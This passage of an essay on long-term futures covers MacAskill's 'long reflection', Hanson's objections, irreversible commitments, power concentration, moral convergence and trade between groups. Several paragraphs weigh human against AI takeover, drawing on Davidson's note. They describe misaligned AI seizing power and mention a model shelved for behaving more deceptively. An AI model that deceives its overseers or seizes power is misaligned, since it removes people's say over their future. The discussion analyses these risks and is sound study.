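The philosopher Will MacAskill proposed a more ambitious pause, called the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early descriptions of it. In interviews from 2018, MacAskill said that humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero. Perhaps ten billion people would then spend ten thousand years debating what is valuable before settling other stars or committing to one kind of civilisation. Elsewhere he suggested a million years. If civilisation lasts a billion years, ten thousand years would be equivalent to about seven hours of an 80-year life, which is less time than most people spend choosing a career.

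MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to offer arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgements and handed over decisions gradually, if at all. This is close to the policy Christiano wanted an AI to follow.

Christiano's plan differs because the competition continues while people think. He imagined many people continuing to live recognisably human lives, raising children and slowly refining their norms, while AI transformed the world around them. But he was unsure how long they would have. He had pictured ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, before anyone settled space, and then conceded that this might not be realistic. He estimated that humanity would lose about a billionth of the future's value for each year it delayed, though a group that delayed alone could still reach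 the nearby stars too late to claim them. His tentative best guess was that people would quickly agree not to let slow thinkers fall far behind, and that the slow thinkers could then take years or decades to deliberate.

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the whole idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), arguing that irreversible change is quite common. People make many small choices in similar ways, and within a few decades these add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. For instance, nobody chose in one decision to build cities around cars, but rebuilding them all would now cost a fortune. Hanson argued that preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

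One defender answered that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, who also promoted the idea, meant that reflection would be worth thousands of years if necessary, not that it would take that long. This makes the proposal sound less extreme, but it doesn't answer Hanson's objection, because small changes also add up over fifty years. Decoupling is less vulnerable to that objection, since it lets the outside world change. But the people deliberating still have to protect themselves from that change, and they will have less and less in common with the world they are supposed to make decisions about.

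MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses its title to mean any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compared seeking such a state to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before deciding where to go. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments win over time. Someone who shares Dai's worries would expect the last requirement to be the hardest to meet.

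### Permanent choices made too early

People could also cut their deliberation short by making a choice they can never undo. Suppose Clara joins a movement at thirty and tells her AI to serve the movement's values for ever, even if she later changes her mind. In the past, such instructions lost their force as people died and their heirs stopped caring. An AI that never dies or changes its goals could carry out her instructions indefinitely.

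Christiano thought most of the 10% he expected people to lose through easy failures would come from the ability to make a mistaken view permanent, rather than from ordinary bad reasoning. He called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment, and was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. He thought totalitarian governments, which people often discuss in connection with this danger, accounted for only a small part of it. A worldwide democracy might also vote to make its convictions permanent.

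If Clara expects skilled manipulators to work on her for centuries, she may sensibly commit to her current values now to protect them. The agreements that Alice and Bob need are also binding commitments, so banning all such commitments would make it harder for people to promise each other fair treatment. A better rule would let people bind how they treat one another but not what they may later believe. MacAskill made a similar distinction in an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026. His approach, which he compared to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, would make a process of deliberation and experiment permanent rather than a particular outcome.

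Keeping options open helps only if the right people are there to use them. MichaelA quotes Lukas Gloor, who thought many people overrated the argument that humanity should survive first and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. In Gloor's view, if careful, modest and compassionate people control the future, most of the worst outcomes have already been avoided. He expected most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before such people are in charge. The value of flexible influence likewise depends on who holds it when decisions are made.

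### When a few people hold most of the influence

The strategy-stealing assumption measures groups by their resources, so it could be true even if ten people owned almost everything. AI makes such concentration easier because rulers would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

Some people think the world might be safer if only one group, rather than a hundred, could build a misaligned superintelligence or a terrible biological weapon. MacAskill told Wiblin that this view was not insane, but he disagreed with it. He thought any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflecting. People who gain absolute power are also far from a random sample, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao show. And rulers are less likely to reflect well, because reflection usually depends on arguing with equals, which a supreme ruler doesn't have.

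If governments are going to build superintelligence, MacAskill would rather have a coalition of democracies do it than a single country. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about 0.03%. The chances would not be independent in practice, because the same technology would tempt every government. But each member would have a reason to insist that their shared AI not help any leader stage a coup.

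A human ruler might even be worse than an unaligned AI. Davidson (2025) leaned towards this view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he called a rough research note. He argued that developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for being selfish. People who seize power are also likely to be worse than average, and may be vengeful or sadistic in ways an AI would not be.

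Davidson also gave reasons why an AI takeover could be worse than a human one. If an AI seizes power, its training has clearly failed in at least one respect and may have failed in others. Future systems will learn mostly from automated tasks, which could leave them with goals that are almost worthless from a human point of view. A human ruler would probably still value friendship and happiness, and might behave better once they had nothing to gain by hurting people. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note recalled that several people had made this comparison before and concluded that a human takeover was probably better on average.

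Davidson's case relies heavily on how pleasant AI systems were in early 2025. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that behaved more deceptively than its predecessor is a reason not to extrapolate from those systems to later ones. But his comparison shows that keeping humans in control is not enough, since most people would have no say in the future in either case.

### Whether everyone would reach the same conclusions

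If everyone who reflected for long enough came to want the same things, it would matter less who held power, and even a dictator might eventually create a wonderful future. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) believed something like this, though MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the essay, did not.

They start from a premise that they defend elsewhere, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. If so, people who agree about nearly everything could still lose most of that value because of the few things they disagree about. Humanity might still reach a mostly great future if most people with power came to hold an accurate moral view and also wanted to act on it. The main argument against expecting this has two branches:

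- Suppose there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinions. These facts would probably seem strange, even alien, to most people. People might learn them and not care. If moral beliefs always motivate people, they might prefer not to learn them.
- Suppose there are no such facts, and the right view for each person is whatever they would accept after reflecting in the way they prefer. People have different intuitions to begin with and different ideas of how to reflect, and nothing guides them all to the same place.

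For example, two people might both conclude that only pleasure matters. They would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If there is no fact of the matter, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to expect them to agree.

People's present agreement about what is valuable may not last. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of these, they may disagree about what they want for its own sake. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles.

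Some agreement also comes from pressure rather than reflection. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If cases like this are common, separating deliberation from competition could make people disagree more, because groups that no longer had to compete or cooperate would have less reason to conform.

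Past moral progress offers limited reassurance, because enslaved people and women campaigned for their own rights, which chickens cannot do, and developers could design digital minds that never complain however badly people treat them. Better advice from AI would correct factual mistakes, but many people may want advice only on how to pursue the values they already have, as politicians do when they choose advisers who share their outlook.

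Greater wealth might make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but there is little sign of this so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion of this, or 6%.

The premise about the narrow target may be the weakest part of their case. If thousands of different futures are nearly as good as the best one, rough agreement would be enough, and their examples suggest that people could reach it. MacAskill was also more hopeful in 2018, at least if there is a correct moral view. He said he would hope that extremely well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it, and that if they did not, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is one.

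### Trade between people who still disagree

If Alice and Bob never agree, decoupling protects what each of them concludes, but the weight each conclusion gets still depends on how well their AI systems competed. But they can both do better than their shares suggest if they want different things.

Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, while a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group every other reachable galaxy, so both would get nearly everything they want. Groups could also share resources. If one cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. AI could help by finding such deals and making contracts that nobody can break. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of trade is the most likely route to a mostly great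 future.

Trade works much less well when each group wants as much as possible of the same thing. Two religions that want to fill the universe with worshippers of different gods have little to offer each other, even though they seem much more like each other than like a group of environmentalists. Very rich people may often be in this position, because once they have satisfied their ordinary wants, they are left with wants that have no limit, which might include owning as many galaxies as possible.

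The timing of a bargain matters even if nobody knows who will win. People today might happily give up distant galaxies in return for a long and comfortable life, but they would have no reason to do so once they had one. This strengthens Christiano's case for early agreements, but it also makes them more dangerous, because people may sign away most of the universe before they have thought about what it is worth to them.

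Trade also needs someone with good values to take part. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the right view and act on it. If ten people chosen at random held all the power, there would be about a 1% chance that one of them was such a person. With ten thousand people, it would be almost certain. Even then, a majority might ban what a minority values most. Threats could do more damage. If groups spent even a small share of resources on carrying them out, this could cancel most of the future's value for anyone who thinks suffering outweighs happiness.

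MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a mostly great future is far from certain, but that trade is a good reason not to despair. In an earlier book, MacAskill had estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After considering these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.
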